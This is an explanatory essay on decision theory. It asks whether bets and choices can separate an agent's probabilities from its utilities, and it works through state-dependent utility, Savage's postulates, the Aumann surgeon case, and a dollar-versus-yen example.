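# Are probability and utility distinct kinds of quantity? How "unlikely" differs from "less important"

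## Why a choice shows only probability multiplied by stakes

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they do not know what will happen. The standard version describes an agent with two kinds of number. A probability, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly the agent expects something to be the case, and a utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. In ordinary talk the two seem to have little to do with each other. "It probably won't rain" is an opinion about the weather, which a forecast might correct, while "I don't mind getting wet" expresses a preference. Yet either remark explains why somebody leaves the umbrella at home. Likewise, in the formal theory, probability and utility affect a choice only through their product, so an observer who sees the choice can often explain it equally well with a higher probability and a smaller utility, or the reverse.

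This matters because a long tradition relies on choices to find out what people believe, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti between the wars to Leonard Savage in the 1950s. De Finetti held that the terms on which a person would bet on an event reveal the probability that person gives it. Jean Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, points out that whoever asks may be consulting an expert to make a decision of her own, with no interest in predicting what the expert would choose. She then needs to separate the expert's beliefs from the expert's likes and dislikes.

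### A bet on a river

Suppose a neighbour offers Anna a bet on whether the river near her home will flood this spring. A *state* is one full way the uncertain facts could be. Only two states matter here, flood and dry, and Anna's decision does not affect which one occurs. An *act* is an option, described by its outcome in each state. If Anna accepts the bet, she gains £30 in the flood state and loses £10 in the dry state. If she declines, nothing changes for her in either state.

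Say that Anna gives a flood probability 0.2 and a dry spring 0.8, and that for sums this small her utility simply equals the number of pounds. To find the expected utility of an act, as Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, explains, one weights the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of the state in which it occurs and adds up the results. Accepting comes to 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × (−10) = −2. Declining comes to 0. So Anna declines, and she would go on declining until the neighbour raised the prize above £40. In general, for an act f that yields the outcome f(s) in state s,

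EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s), s),

where the sum runs over all the states. The second s, inside the utility, is absent from the usual textbook formula. It allows the same prize to have different values in different states, which is what decision theorists mean by *state-dependent utility*. So far it does no work, since a pound is worth 1 to Anna whether or not the valley is under water.

Now take any other probability q that is positive wherever p is, and define a new utility by v(x, s) = [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x, s). Then

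Σ q(s) · v(f(s), s) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s), s) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s), s).

The q's cancel, so every act keeps the same expected utility, and the ranking of all acts, including those nobody has offered, stays the same. This operation, *rescaling between states*, multiplies a state's probability by some factor and divides the utilities in that state by the same factor. Since probabilities must sum to 1, raising the probability of one state lowers it elsewhere, so utilities shrink in the state that became more probable and grow where probability fell. With q equal to one half for each state, Anna's bet looks like this.

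| Accepting the bet | Flood | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Utility u | 30 | −10 |
| Product | 6 | −8 |
| Probability q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Factor p/q | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Utility v | 12 | −16 |
| Product | 6 | −8 |

In the upper half of the table, Anna thinks a flood is unlikely. In the lower half, she thinks a flood is as likely as not, but that little she can affect matters if it floods. On that view, a pound is worth a quarter as much to her in a flooded valley as in a dry one, perhaps because the shops are shut, the roads are gone and there is nothing to spend it on. Her prize still has to pass £40 before she accepts the bet, because 0.5 × 0.4 × 40 and 0.5 × 1.6 × 10 both equal 8. Even if the neighbour varies the sums or offers her the other side of the bet, he can learn only that a pound in the flood state counts for a quarter as much in her decisions as a pound in the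 dry state. He cannot tell whether that is because of her opinion of the river or her use for the money.

The bets don't even settle which state Anna thinks is more likely. The draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* notes that p and q may have very little in common, and that an event that is more probable than another under p can be less probable under q. Let q give the flood 0.8 and the dry spring 0.2. The factors are then 0.25 and 4, accepting has utility 7.5 in the flood and −40 in the dry spring, and the products are 6 and −8 as before. Under q, Anna expects a flood and has little use for money if it comes.

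The condition that q be positive wherever p is does rule something out. If q gave the flood probability 0, no finite utility could make up for it, and Anna's interest in the size of the flood prize would become inexplicable. In the other direction there is more room. Where p is zero and q is positive, v comes out as 0 for every prize, so that a state the first reading treats as impossible turns into a possible state in which nothing is at stake. (The draft lets v take any value at all where p is zero. That is safe only if q is zero there too.)

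Baccelli (2019) observes in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that one of the permissible q's always treats every state as equally probable. So an observer can describe any agent of this kind as considering every state equally likely, and attribute all the differences between states to how much things matter in them. Some people consider this more than a trick. The forum post *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* treats probabilities in general as "weights on how much you care about different possible universes". In its example, a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads, and someone who holds this view cares nine times as much about the futures where it lands heads as about those where it lands tails. Rescaling to equal probabilities gives the same ratio, because it multiplies the stakes by 1.8 for heads and 0.2 for tails.

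Some doubts about what a choice reveals are easier to resolve than this one. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, another forum post, describes an investor who is cautious either because a loss would hurt him badly (perhaps the money is his retirement fund) or because he overestimates the chance of a loss. His caution alone doesn't show which, but further choices might. An investor who merely hates losing money will be as reluctant to bet on a fall in prices as on a rise, while one who thinks a fall likely enough will be glad to bet on it. The first investor's dislike applies to a loss in any state, so moving the losses between states reveals it. In a rescaling, the factor applies to the state itself and stays there when the prizes move, so no rearrangement of the prizes can reveal it.

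### Unlikely, bad, and low in stakes

The second reading of Anna's choice concerns only the *stakes* in a state, which are the differences in utility between the outcomes that the available acts would yield in that state. It does not concern how good or bad a flood would be. Suppose that a flood would ruin Anna's garden, a loss she puts at 500, whether or not she accepts the bet. Under her original probabilities, the expected utility of accepting is now 0.2 × (30 − 500) + 0.8 × (−10) = −102, and that of declining is 0.2 × (−500) = −100. She still declines, and the gap is still 2, because a loss that occurs under every act cancels out of the comparison, whatever its size.

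A bad state can therefore have high stakes or low ones. If Anna has no insurance, she may badly need each pound for repairs after a flood, so money matters more to her then than in a dry spring. If the flood takes everything and she leaves the valley for good, £30 may hardly matter to her.

Baccelli gives an example that separates probability, utility and stakes. An outsider who wants to predict a country's election consults a local expert. She believes that a certain candidate will win, but she opposes him so passionately that no payoff would matter to her if he did. For example, she might give his victory a probability of 0.9 and a utility of −1,000, however much money she has made. She is then offered a bet that pays £50 if he wins and loses £1 if he does not. This would be a very good bet for anyone with her opinion and an ordinary attitude to money. For her, the expected utility of accepting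 is 0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × (−1) = −900.1, and that of declining is −900. She declines, and no larger prize would change her mind, because she has nothing to win or lose by her bets if he wins. An outsider who took her bets as a guide would conclude that she thinks the candidate has no chance, even though she thinks he will probably win.

Caring less about a state is also different from wishing it away. Wishing a flood away means preferring the dry state to the flood state, whereas the factor 0.4 concerns comparisons within one state. In the example where the flood ruins her garden, Anna wishes the flood away but makes the same bets as before. An angler who looks forward to high water might still have little use for money while it lasts. Anna's wish would show in her behaviour if she could change the chance of a flood, for instance by raising the river bank, but none of the acts considered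 so far do that.

Rescaled utilities can mislead because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. If we add 100 to all of Anna's original utilities, which doesn't change her preferences, and then rescale to equal probabilities, declining the bet has utility 40 in the flood state and 160 in the dry state. This makes it look as though she greatly prefers a dry spring, but she may not, because the gap of 120 comes entirely from where the zero was before the rescaling.

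### Representation theorems

So far we have stipulated Anna's probabilities and utilities, but an observer must infer them from her preferences. The observer can use a *representation theorem*, a proof that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then there exist a probability function and a utility function such that the agent weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when EU(f) ≥ EU(g). Typical axioms are completeness (the agent can compare any two acts) and transitivity (if f is at least as good as g, and g as good as h, then f is at least as good as h). A pair of functions that reproduces the preferences in this way is a *representation* of them.

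Such a theorem normally has two clauses. The existence clause guarantees at least one representation, and the uniqueness clause limits how much the representations can differ. The uniqueness clause matters more here, because if many very different pairs of probability and utility fit, nobody could infer a belief from any one of them. In Savage's theorem, whose axioms are discussed with the next case, the probability is unique, and the utility is unique apart from its zero and unit. This seems to contradict the rescaling identity directly.

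Even when an agent's preferences satisfy the usual axioms, they determine unique probabilities only if we assume that each prize has the same utility in every state. Baccelli shows this with an agent who, for any two prizes x and y, is indifferent between getting x if an event E happens and y if it doesn't, and getting them the other way round. The usual conclusion is that E has probability 1/2 for this agent. But the preferences fit equally well with a probability of 1/3 for E and 2/3 for its failure, provided that utilities are multiplied by 3/2 if E happens and by 3/4 if it doesn't. The axioms can't exclude this alternative, because they are conditions on preferences and the preferences are the same. To single out the probability of 1/2, we must also assume that the agent's utilities don't vary with the state, and in Baccelli's view that assumption is not a behavioural one.

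Ramsey tried to ensure that the utilities match by starting from an "ethically neutral" event, one which the agent does not mind happening or failing to happen. If an agent values each prize equally with and without the event, the utilities match and the even bet reveals a probability of 1/2. But Anna can never choose between £30 with a flood and £30 without one, because she can't choose whether there is a flood. Baccelli objects that Ramsey's method assumes the problem is already solved, which seems right as far as bets are concerned.

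How much is lost depends on what the numbers are for. Thoma distinguishes realists, who take utilities (and usually probabilities) to measure something in the agent's psychology, from constructivists, who take both to be a convenient summary of preferences. A constructivist can simply adopt state-independent utility as a convention. For a realist, there is a fact about whether Anna thinks a flood unlikely, and her bets do not reveal it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* allow that the functions derived in Savage's theorem need not match an agent's actual beliefs and desires, but suggest that inference to the best explanation favours supposing that they do. That may well be good advice about Anna, but it would be bad advice about the election expert, because the outsider knows something about the expert's feelings that her bets could not have revealed.

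The following cases therefore raise two questions. Do an agent's choices determine how the product divides into a probability and a utility? Where they do not, does anything else determine it, such as what the agent says, how the agent responds to new evidence, or some fact about the agent's mind?

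## The husband and the operation: how Savage's theory arrives at one probability

Rescaling shows that countless probabilities fit the same bets, but Leonard Savage proved a theorem that gives an agent exactly one. The case of a husband whose wife faces a dangerous operation shows how both can be true. The game theorist Robert Aumann described this man in a private letter to Savage, adding that money would mean little to the man if his wife died. The economist Jacques Drèze later published Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987) with Savage's reply in his own *Essays on Economic Decisions under Uncertainty*. Baccelli retells the case with Mr Smith as the husband, a surgeon who knows the procedure. His wife may rely on his opinion to decide whether to have the operation, so she asks a decision theorist to find out what he thinks by offering him bets.

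Suppose Smith gives his wife's survival a probability of 0.5, and a dollar is worth 1 to him if she lives and 0.25 if she dies. A bet that pays $100 if she lives then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50, and a bet that pays $100 if she dies has 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, so he values the first bet four times as highly. Someone who valued a dollar equally in both cases would do this only if he thought survival four times as probable as death, or 0.8 against 0.2. The theorist therefore reports 0.8, and Mrs Smith may agree to an operation that her husband thinks is as likely to kill her as to cure her.

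### How Savage defines "more probable"

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage starts from an agent's preferences among acts and tries to derive everything else from them. He calls the outcomes of acts *consequences*. An event is a set of states, such as those in which Mrs Smith survives. A *constant act* yields the same consequence in every state, for example $100 whatever happens. Preferring one consequence to another means preferring the constant act that yields the first to the constant act that yields the second.

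To find out which of two events Smith considers more probable, Savage would let him choose which of them to put a given prize on. The philosophers Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, set out the definition. Let (a, E, b) stand for the act that yields a if event E happens and b if it doesn't. Then E is at least as probable as F for an agent if, for any consequences a and b such that a is at least as good as b,

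(a, E, b) ≽ (a, F, b),

where ≽ means that the agent likes the act on the left at least as much as the act on the right. Smith says nothing about his expectations at any point. The idea is simply that somebody who wants the better prize will put it on the event that he thinks more likely to happen.

This ranks events by probability. To assign numbers, the theorist adds a wheel of fortune that has nothing to do with the operation and whose rim can be marked off into shares of any size. Smith chooses between $100 if his wife dies and $100 if she lives *and* the wheel stops within the marked share. He is indifferent when the share is a quarter, because both bets are then worth 0.5 × 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 to him. By Savage's definition, her death is therefore as probable as her survival together with a one-in-four result on the wheel. This makes her death a quarter as probable as her survival, and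 since the two probabilities add up to 1, they must be 0.2 and 0.8.

### What the postulates require

Savage proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy his seven postulates, P1 to P7, exactly one probability function agrees with the order of events defined above. Together with a utility function, this probability function reproduces all the agent's preferences.

P1 combines completeness and transitivity. P2, the sure-thing principle, concerns acts that have the same outcome in some states. If two bets both pay Smith $40 if his wife dies, his choice between them must stay the same when $10 replaces the $40 in both. We can therefore speak of his preferences *given* that she lives, because what the bets pay if she dies doesn't matter. P5 requires only that the agent not be indifferent between everything. P6 guarantees that events can be divided as finely as the measurement needs, and here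 the wheel provides those divisions. P7 is technical. The remaining two, P3 and P4, are meant to ensure that a prize is worth the same to the agent in every state.

Under P3, an agent who prefers consequence x to consequence y also prefers x to y given any event that is not null. An event is *null* for an agent who does not care what any act yields if it occurs. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler (1991) mention an ordinary case in which P3 fails. Someone taking a stroll in the park may prefer to have an umbrella if it rains and not to have one if the sun shines.

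Baccelli constructs a version of Smith whose preferences about money violate P3. If his wife died, this Smith would give up all worldly concerns for prayer, so that x dollars would have a utility of −x. Suppose her survival has a probability of 2/3. He prefers $1 for certain to nothing, since its expected utility, 2/3 − 1/3, is positive, but given her death he would rather have nothing. His bets are useless as evidence of what he believes. A bet on an impossible event never pays, so it is equivalent to getting nothing, and he prefers nothing to a bet that pays $1 if his wife dies. By Savage's definition he therefore considers an impossible event more probable than her death.

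Under P4, the size of the prize must not affect which event Smith prefers to bet on. If he prefers a $100 prize on E to the same prize on F, he must also prefer a $9 prize on E to the same prize on F, and the same goes for every other pair of a better and a worse consequence. Without P4, "more probable" would have no settled meaning, because the ranking of events could change with the prize offered.

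Another of Baccelli's husbands would become cautious as a widower and drop every ambitious plan. For him x dollars would then be worth √x, so $1 would keep its value, $9 would be worth what $3 was before, and $100 what $10 was. Survival and death each have a probability of 0.5. The share of the theorist's wheel at which he is indifferent depends on the prize. It is a tenth of the rim for $100, a third for $9, and the whole rim for $1. The table compares him with the husband for whom every dollar loses three quarters of its value.

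| Prize | Cautious husband: value if she dies | Survival probability inferred | Husband who values each dollar at a quarter: value if she dies | Survival probability inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| $9 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.80 |
| $100 | 10 | 0.91 | 25 | 0.80 |

The $1 bets happen to give the cautious husband's real opinion, but the theorist can't tell from his choices that those are the bets to trust. She can at least see that different bets give different results.

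Karni and Schmeidler use the same square root in a less dramatic example about life insurance. A policyholder, who is as likely to be alive as dead at the relevant time, is more averse to risk over money he leaves behind than over money he can spend himself. He can bet on an event of probability 1/20 in which he is alive or an event of probability 1/3 in which he is dead. With a prize of $100, he bets on the event in which he is alive, because 100/20 = 5 is more than √100/3, about 3.3. With a prize of $25, he switches, because 25/20 = 1.25 is less than √25/3, about 1.7. This switch violates P4, the only postulate he doesn't satisfy.

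Neither man is being irrational. A widower may have good reasons for caution and still have definite beliefs about the operation. P4 is a consistency condition, but Baccelli argues that the measurement technique requires this consistency, and that we shouldn't be too quick to demand it of the attitudes we want to measure. De Finetti could infer beliefs from bets only for people who were risk-neutral, whereas Savage can allow for any attitude to risk, provided that the agent has the same one in every state.

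### When every prize loses the same share of its value

The husband for whom every dollar loses three quarters of its value is a harder case for Savage, because he violates none of Savage's postulates. He prefers more money to less whether his wife lives or dies, so P3 holds. The wheel yields 0.8 for every prize, so P4 holds too. Savage's theorem therefore assigns him a probability of 0.8 for survival and a utility of 1 per dollar in every state. These predict his choices correctly, because they differ from his own beliefs and values only by a rescaling between states and a change of unit.

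P4 fails to exclude him because it constrains only proportions. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, explain that P3 provides state-independence in an "ordinal" sense, which means that the agent ranks prizes in the same order in every state. It is mainly P4 that provides it in a "cardinal" sense, which concerns how the differences between prizes compare. If Smith's wife lives, the step from $9 to $100 is about ten times as big for him as the step from nothing to $9. For the cautious husband the ratio falls to 7/3 if she dies, and P4 fails. If every dollar loses three quarters of its value, the ratio stays where it was. (Baccelli would drop the words "ordinal" and "cardinal" here, since they suggest that whoever satisfies P4 must satisfy P3 as well. The husband who turns to prayer satisfies P4 and violates P3.)

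Baccelli therefore restates the theorem's uniqueness clause. If utilities may vary with the state, any other probability can replace Savage's as long as it is positive for every event that is not null. So the theorist can properly tell Mrs Smith only that her husband considers neither outcome impossible.

She can say even less about null events. Suppose that Smith, like the election expert, would be too devastated to care about money if his wife died. Every postulate still holds, but her death is now a null event, and Savage gives it a probability of 0. Baccelli calls an event *cognitively null* if the agent thinks it has no chance of happening, and *conatively null* if the agent has nothing to gain or lose in it. Her death is conatively null for Smith, but Savage treats it as cognitively null. A theorist who relied on the postulates would therefore reject the cautious husband, whose bets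 for a dollar reflect his real opinion, and accept the devastated one, whose bets suggest that the operation cannot fail.

Karni and Schmeidler replace P4 with a weaker postulate. It requires a person's choice of which event to bet on to stay the same when the prizes change, but only if both events fall within the same part of some division of the states, such as "she lives" and "she dies". They prove that preferences then determine the probabilities within each part, but not how much weight each part has relative to the others. Smith's bets could therefore still reveal how likely he thinks his wife is to be home within a week if she survives, assuming that money matters equally to him however long she stays in hospital.

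To fix the weights between the parts, Karni and Schmeidler suggest the convention of setting the value of the first dollar gained to 1 in every state. For Smith this gives 0.8 again. They claim only that such a number is useful in economics, not that it expresses anyone's opinion. It is useful because a risk-averse agent will put some money into a risky asset exactly when its expected gain by these probabilities exceeds what a riskless asset yields. Smith would buy a share in a venture that gains $30 if his wife lives and loses $100 if she dies, since 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4, even though by his actual beliefs he can expect to lose $35 on it.

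### Savage's reply

According to Baccelli, Savage replied that cases like this one misdescribe the consequences. Smith stands to win either $100 with his wife alive or $100 with his wife dead, and these need not be worth the same to him. If the description of a consequence includes everything that affects its value, the consequence will have the same value in whichever state of the world it occurs.

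His book already follows this policy. In its best-known example, a man is finishing an omelette after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl. He can break a sixth egg, which may be rotten, straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage describes the result of throwing it away as a five-egg omelette if the egg was rotten, and as a five-egg omelette and one good egg destroyed if it was good. The omelette is the same either way, and a man who throws the egg away unopened never learns whether it was good. In *States of nature and the nature of states*, the economist Karni (2017) counts the two results as a single consequence, because he admits only consequences that people can perceive. But a man who hates waste may care whether the egg was good even if he never finds out, and to that extent Savage's finer description seems fair.

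Applied to Smith, the policy would even lead to the right probability. If the consequences include "wife alive and $100" and "wife alive and nothing", Smith can choose between getting the $100 if the operation succeeds and getting it if the operation fails, with his wife alive in both cases. The money is worth the same to him either way, so he is indifferent, which gives a probability of 0.5. But both acts require his wife to be alive even if the operation has killed her.

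Baccelli objects that the new set of consequences generates infinitely many impossible acts of this kind. Suppose there are only two states, success and failure, and two sums of money, nothing and $100. Adding whether she is alive gives four consequences. Savage allows an act to attach any consequence to any state, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 acts. Only 2 × 2 = 4 of these could occur, namely those that attach a consequence with her alive to success and one with her dead to failure. The other twelve are impossible, including all four constant acts. Worse, Savage's definition compares success with failure by attaching one consequence to success and another to failure, then swapping them, so the comparison always requires an impossible act.

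People often have preferences about things they can't get, and Smith can easily say that he would prefer his wife's recovery and $100 to her recovery alone. But the theorist also needs him to keep giving failure a probability of 0.5 while he imagines a failure that does his wife no harm. Even if he can, he is reporting what he would prefer in an imaginary situation, and nobody can ever observe him making the choice. This is a considerable loss, since Savage set out to derive belief from preferences among acts, and economists value his theorem because they take those preferences to be observable choices. Some later remedies openly accept hypothetical preferences and elicit them in a less paradoxical form.

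Baccelli also objects that the reply would leave no preferences that could count against P3 and P4. These postulates are conditions that somebody's preferences might fail to meet, but the theorist could treat every failure as a sign that she had described the consequences too coarsely. Nor could anyone then express the idea that money is worth less to a person in poor health, as insurance economists routinely do with state-dependent utility. Smith's case would no longer be a counterexample, but only because the theory could not state it.

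### Two constant acts instead of all of them

Impossible acts appear in Savage's simplest examples too. One consequence in the omelette case is a six-egg omelette, which requires the sixth egg to be good. Gaifman and Liu point out that Savage's derivation of utility tacitly assumes a constant act for every consequence, so some act must yield a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. The same problem arises in Savage's picnic example, where a woman must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet without knowing whether her friends will go to the water. Savage says the consequences should be things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on the beach with a new racquet while the friends swim. The constant act for the swim would have to give her the pleasures of swimming even while she sits on the beach with the racquet.

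Peter Fishburn noticed the assumption in 1970 and knew of no axiom system that avoided it. Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough for any problem with finitely many events, acts and consequences. They reject the obvious alternative of replacing each consequence with a sum of money that the agent considers equally good, because the great attraction of Savage's theory is that it can evaluate things other than money.

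They begin with a better constant act c₁ and a worse one c₀. Savage's derivation of probability needs only these two, so every event E gets a probability μ(E) as before. They then assign utilities to whole acts. For an act f that the agent ranks between c₀ and c₁, they find an event E such that the agent is indifferent between f and an act that yields c₁ if E happens and c₀ if it doesn't. The utility of f is μ(E), so c₁ has utility 1 and c₀ has utility 0. If f is better than c₁, they look for an event E such that getting f's consequences if E happens, and c₀ otherwise, is as good as c₁. The utility of f is then 1/μ(E).

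Suppose c₁ is a day off work, c₀ is an ordinary working day, and the cook is indifferent between breaking the egg into the bowl and a 0.3 chance of a day off. Breaking the egg into the bowl then has a utility of 0.3. The six-egg omelette contributes to the value of an act that can produce it, and the cook never has to imagine making one with a rotten egg.

This improves the treatment of the omelette but not of Mrs Smith's case. With $100 and nothing as the two constant acts, the husband who values each dollar a quarter as much in one state as in the other still gets a probability of 0.8. The method assumes that the difference between c₁ and c₀ is worth the same in every state, and for him it is not.

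The cautious husband's case is arguably worse than before. P4 requires bets with different pairs of constant acts to agree, so it requires nothing when there is only one pair, and he now satisfies P1 to P6. If the constant acts are $100 and nothing, his probability of survival is 10/11, or about 0.91, and on a scale where $100 is worth 1, he values $25 at 0.25 if his wife lives and at 0.5 if she dies. If they are $9 and nothing, his probability of survival is 0.75. Either description reproduces all his choices. Under Savage's own assumptions, the theorist would have had both pairs of prizes, and she could have seen from their disagreement that the value of money to him depends on the operation. With a single pair, she gets one probability and no sign that another pair would have given a different one.

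## Dollars and yen: one set of preferences, two probability distributions

Savage's theorem gives an agent a unique probability, assuming that a constant act is worth the same in every state. But which acts are constant depends on how we describe the prizes, and we can often describe them in more than one way. In *State-Dependent Utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) give an example with two currencies, where the same preferences lead to a different "unique" probability for each currency. Both probabilities come with a utility that doesn't vary with the state, so the assumption isn't enough to single out one of them.

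Suppose an agent, Clara, bets on next month's exchange rate. In the three possible states, a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen. Clara pays for her bets and collects her winnings only after the bank announces the rate, when she can exchange either currency for the other without charge. To her, a bet that pays $1 in the first state is therefore the same act as one that pays 100 yen in that state.

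An interviewer from New York offers Clara three tickets, each paying $1 in a different state of the world. She is indifferent between them. The interviewer assumes a dollar is worth the same to her in every state and concludes that she gives each state a probability of 1/3.

An interviewer from Tokyo offers her tickets in yen. She is indifferent between 100 yen in the first state, 125 yen in the second and 150 yen in the third, because each of these is $1 by another name. If a yen is worth the same to her in every state, her probabilities must satisfy

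100 q₁ = 125 q₂ = 150 q₃,

which makes them proportional to 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150. Those three fractions add up to 0.024667, and dividing each by the total gives 0.4054, 0.3243 and 0.2703.

| Yen to the dollar | 100 | 125 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from dollar bets | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| Utility of a dollar | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of a yen | 0.0100 | 0.0080 | 0.0067 |
| Probability from yen bets | 0.4054 | 0.3243 | 0.2703 |
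| Utility of a dollar | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| Utility of a yen | 0.0082 | 0.0082 | 0.0082 |

The two halves of the table differ by a rescaling between states. The New York interviewer describes the yen as changing in value between states, and the Tokyo interviewer describes the dollar that way. The two currencies can't both have constant value, because then their exchange rate would be the same in every state.

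Clara satisfies Savage's postulates in either currency. Her expected utilities put all the acts in one consistent order, as P1 and P2 require. She prefers more dollars to fewer in every state, and therefore more yen to fewer, so P3 holds. P4 holds because, in either currency, multiplying a prize by ten multiplies its value by ten in every state, so the size of the prize never changes which state she would rather bet on. P5 holds trivially, a wheel of fortune divides the states finely enough for P6, and P7 makes no difference as long as each bet has finitely many possible payouts. Her preferences don't have the inconsistency that exposed the cautious husband.

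The interviewers also agree on the rate at which Clara would exchange the currencies in advance. Suppose she can promise to hand over one dollar next month, whatever the rate, in return for a fixed number of yen. By the New York probabilities, a yen will be worth (0.01 + 0.008 + 0.00667)/3 = 0.008222 dollars on average, so she wants 1/0.008222 = 121.62 yen for her dollar. By the Tokyo probabilities, a dollar will be worth 0.4054 × 100 + 0.3243 × 125 + 0.2703 × 150 = 121.62 yen on average, so she wants the same amount. But the interviewers disagree about the rate she expects, which is 125 yen per dollar by the New York probabilities and 121.62 by the Tokyo ones.

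### Reading probabilities off prices

Suppose Clara does think the three rates equally likely, and a dollar is worth the same to her at each. The Tokyo interviewer then wrongly reports that she thinks a rate of 100 is one and a half times as likely as a rate of 150. Clara's bets are not mistaken. She values a yen ticket on a rate of 100 more highly because a yen is worth more at that rate, and the interviewer takes this for a difference in probability.

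De Finetti's method is especially vulnerable to this. He defined a person's *prevision* of an uncertain quantity as the price at which that person would be willing to either buy or sell it. The probability of an event is the prevision of a ticket that pays one unit of money if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A set of previsions is *coherent* if no combination of trades at those prices guarantees a loss, and de Finetti showed that coherent ticket prices obey the laws of probability.

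Clara will pay $3.33 for a ticket that pays $10 if the rate is 100, and 405.4 yen for a ticket that pays 1,000 yen if the rate is 100. A full set of dollar tickets, one for each state, costs her $10, and a full set of yen tickets costs 1,000 yen, so each set of prices is coherent.

A bookmaker cannot guarantee himself a profit from Clara, even though she prices the same event at a third in dollars and at two fifths in yen. Suppose he buys the dollar ticket from her for $3.33 and sells her the yen ticket for 405.4 yen. If the rate turns out to be 100, he makes $6.67 on the dollar ticket and loses 594.6 yen, or $5.95, on the yen ticket, so he gains 72 cents. If the rate is 125, he loses his $3.33 and keeps her 405.4 yen, now worth $3.24, so he loses 9 cents. If it is 150, the same yen are worth only $2.70, and he loses 63 cents. By Clara's dollar probabilities, he can expect to break even.

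De Finetti's coherence theorem still holds, but the price Clara puts on a ticket may not match how likely she thinks the event is. The number 0.4054 obeys the laws of probability, but whether it is her probability for the event depends on whether a yen is worth the same to her in every state. Risk aversion doesn't explain the problem, because Clara is risk-neutral in both currencies. Smaller bets wouldn't fix it, since a one-yen ticket distorts the answer by the same factor as a thousand-yen ticket. Financial economists face the same problem when they calculate "risk-neutral" probabilities from market prices.

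### Savage's small worlds

Savage came across a version of the problem while asking how his theory could apply to everyday decisions. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he imagines a person who makes only one decision, how to live, and considers everything that might bear on it. He calls the states of this ideal problem the *grand world*. Real people divide this decision into smaller ones, and Savage wanted to know when they can safely consider one of these by itself.

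His example is a man called Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The convertible is fragile, and will be worth having only if Jones manages to arrange a long vacation somewhere warm and scenic. The money will be worth more to him if someone in his family falls ill, and less if there is heavy inflation. So what Jones calls a consequence, and would naturally treat as certain, is really an act with uncertain consequences of its own.

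A *small world* treats such acts as sure consequences and groups the states of the grand world into coarser ones. If a small world satisfies the postulates, Savage calls it a *pseudo-microcosm*. It is a *microcosm* only if its probabilities and utilities also match those of the grand world. Savage shows that they can differ, using an example with integrals over a square, but four grand-world states are enough to show this.

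Suppose Jones can enter one of two competitions. One awards him the convertible if he gets his vacation, and the other if he doesn't. The small world has only two states, vacation and no vacation. The grand world has four, because the summer can also be sunny or wet. Each of the four has a probability of 1/4, and the table shows how much better it would be for Jones to win the convertible than to win nothing.

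| Utility of the convertible | Sunny | Wet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacation | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| No vacation | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Winning the car if he gets the vacation has an expected utility of 0.5 × 6 = 3, and winning it if he doesn't has 0.5 × 2 = 1. An interviewer who considers only the small world, and treats the convertible as a sure consequence, will infer that Jones thinks the vacation three times as likely as not. That makes its probability 0.75, when Jones in fact gives it 0.5. Savage's general formula is

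Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where h is the better prize and g the worse one, P(B) is the grand-world probability of an event B, and Q(B) is the probability that the small world assigns to it. The first expectation is the average gap in utility between the prizes if B happens, and the second is the average gap overall. For the vacation, this gives 0.5 × 6/4 = 0.75.

Checking the postulates doesn't reveal the error. The convertible is better than nothing with or without a vacation, so P3 holds, and Savage notes that P4 holds automatically when there are only two consequences. We can again add a wheel of fortune to satisfy P6. Savage was surprised to find that the utilities always carry over from the grand world even when the probabilities don't. In the example, the convertible's utility is 4, its overall average, and multiplying this by 0.75 and 0.25 gives the right values for the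 two competitions, 3 and 1.

Schervish and colleagues argue that this is the currency example again, with different acts counted as constant. In the small world the convertible counts as constant, while in the grand world a unit of utility does, and a convertible "exchanges" for six units with a vacation but only two without. With a yen in place of the convertible and a dollar in place of the unit of utility, Savage's formula gives the Tokyo interviewer's probabilities. The weather affects the result only through these averages. If the convertible were worth six units with a vacation and two without one whatever the weather, the vacation would still be three times as likely as not in the small world.

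This comparison casts doubt on Savage's diagnosis. He attributed the mismatch to how the small world is constructed, which suggests that a full enough description of the states would remove it. But Clara's three states include everything that affects her winnings, and the mismatch remains. Even the grand-world probability P is unique only if we have already decided which grand-world consequences keep the same value in every state, because we can rescale between grand-world states as we can between any others.

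Savage saw that some such assumption was necessary. A pseudo-microcosm is a microcosm only if the difference in expected utility between two prizes is the same whichever small-world event occurs. Two prizes that each have a fixed utility throughout the grand world are enough to meet this condition, but he admitted that nobody could check that their utilities are fixed "without taking the grand world much too seriously". He thought the risk of being misled was remote, though he called the lack of a practical test "ground for caution". He felt surest about a lottery in which someone draws numbered tickets from a drum, since the number on a ticket doesn't affect what a car or a thousand dollars is worth.

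That seems right about the drum, and it is also why the wheel of fortune was safe to use on Mr Smith. But people usually ask experts about operations, elections and exchange rates, which can easily change what money is worth to the expert. Jones's fear of inflation is an example, so the risk was probably less remote than Savage thought.

### Is either currency really constant?

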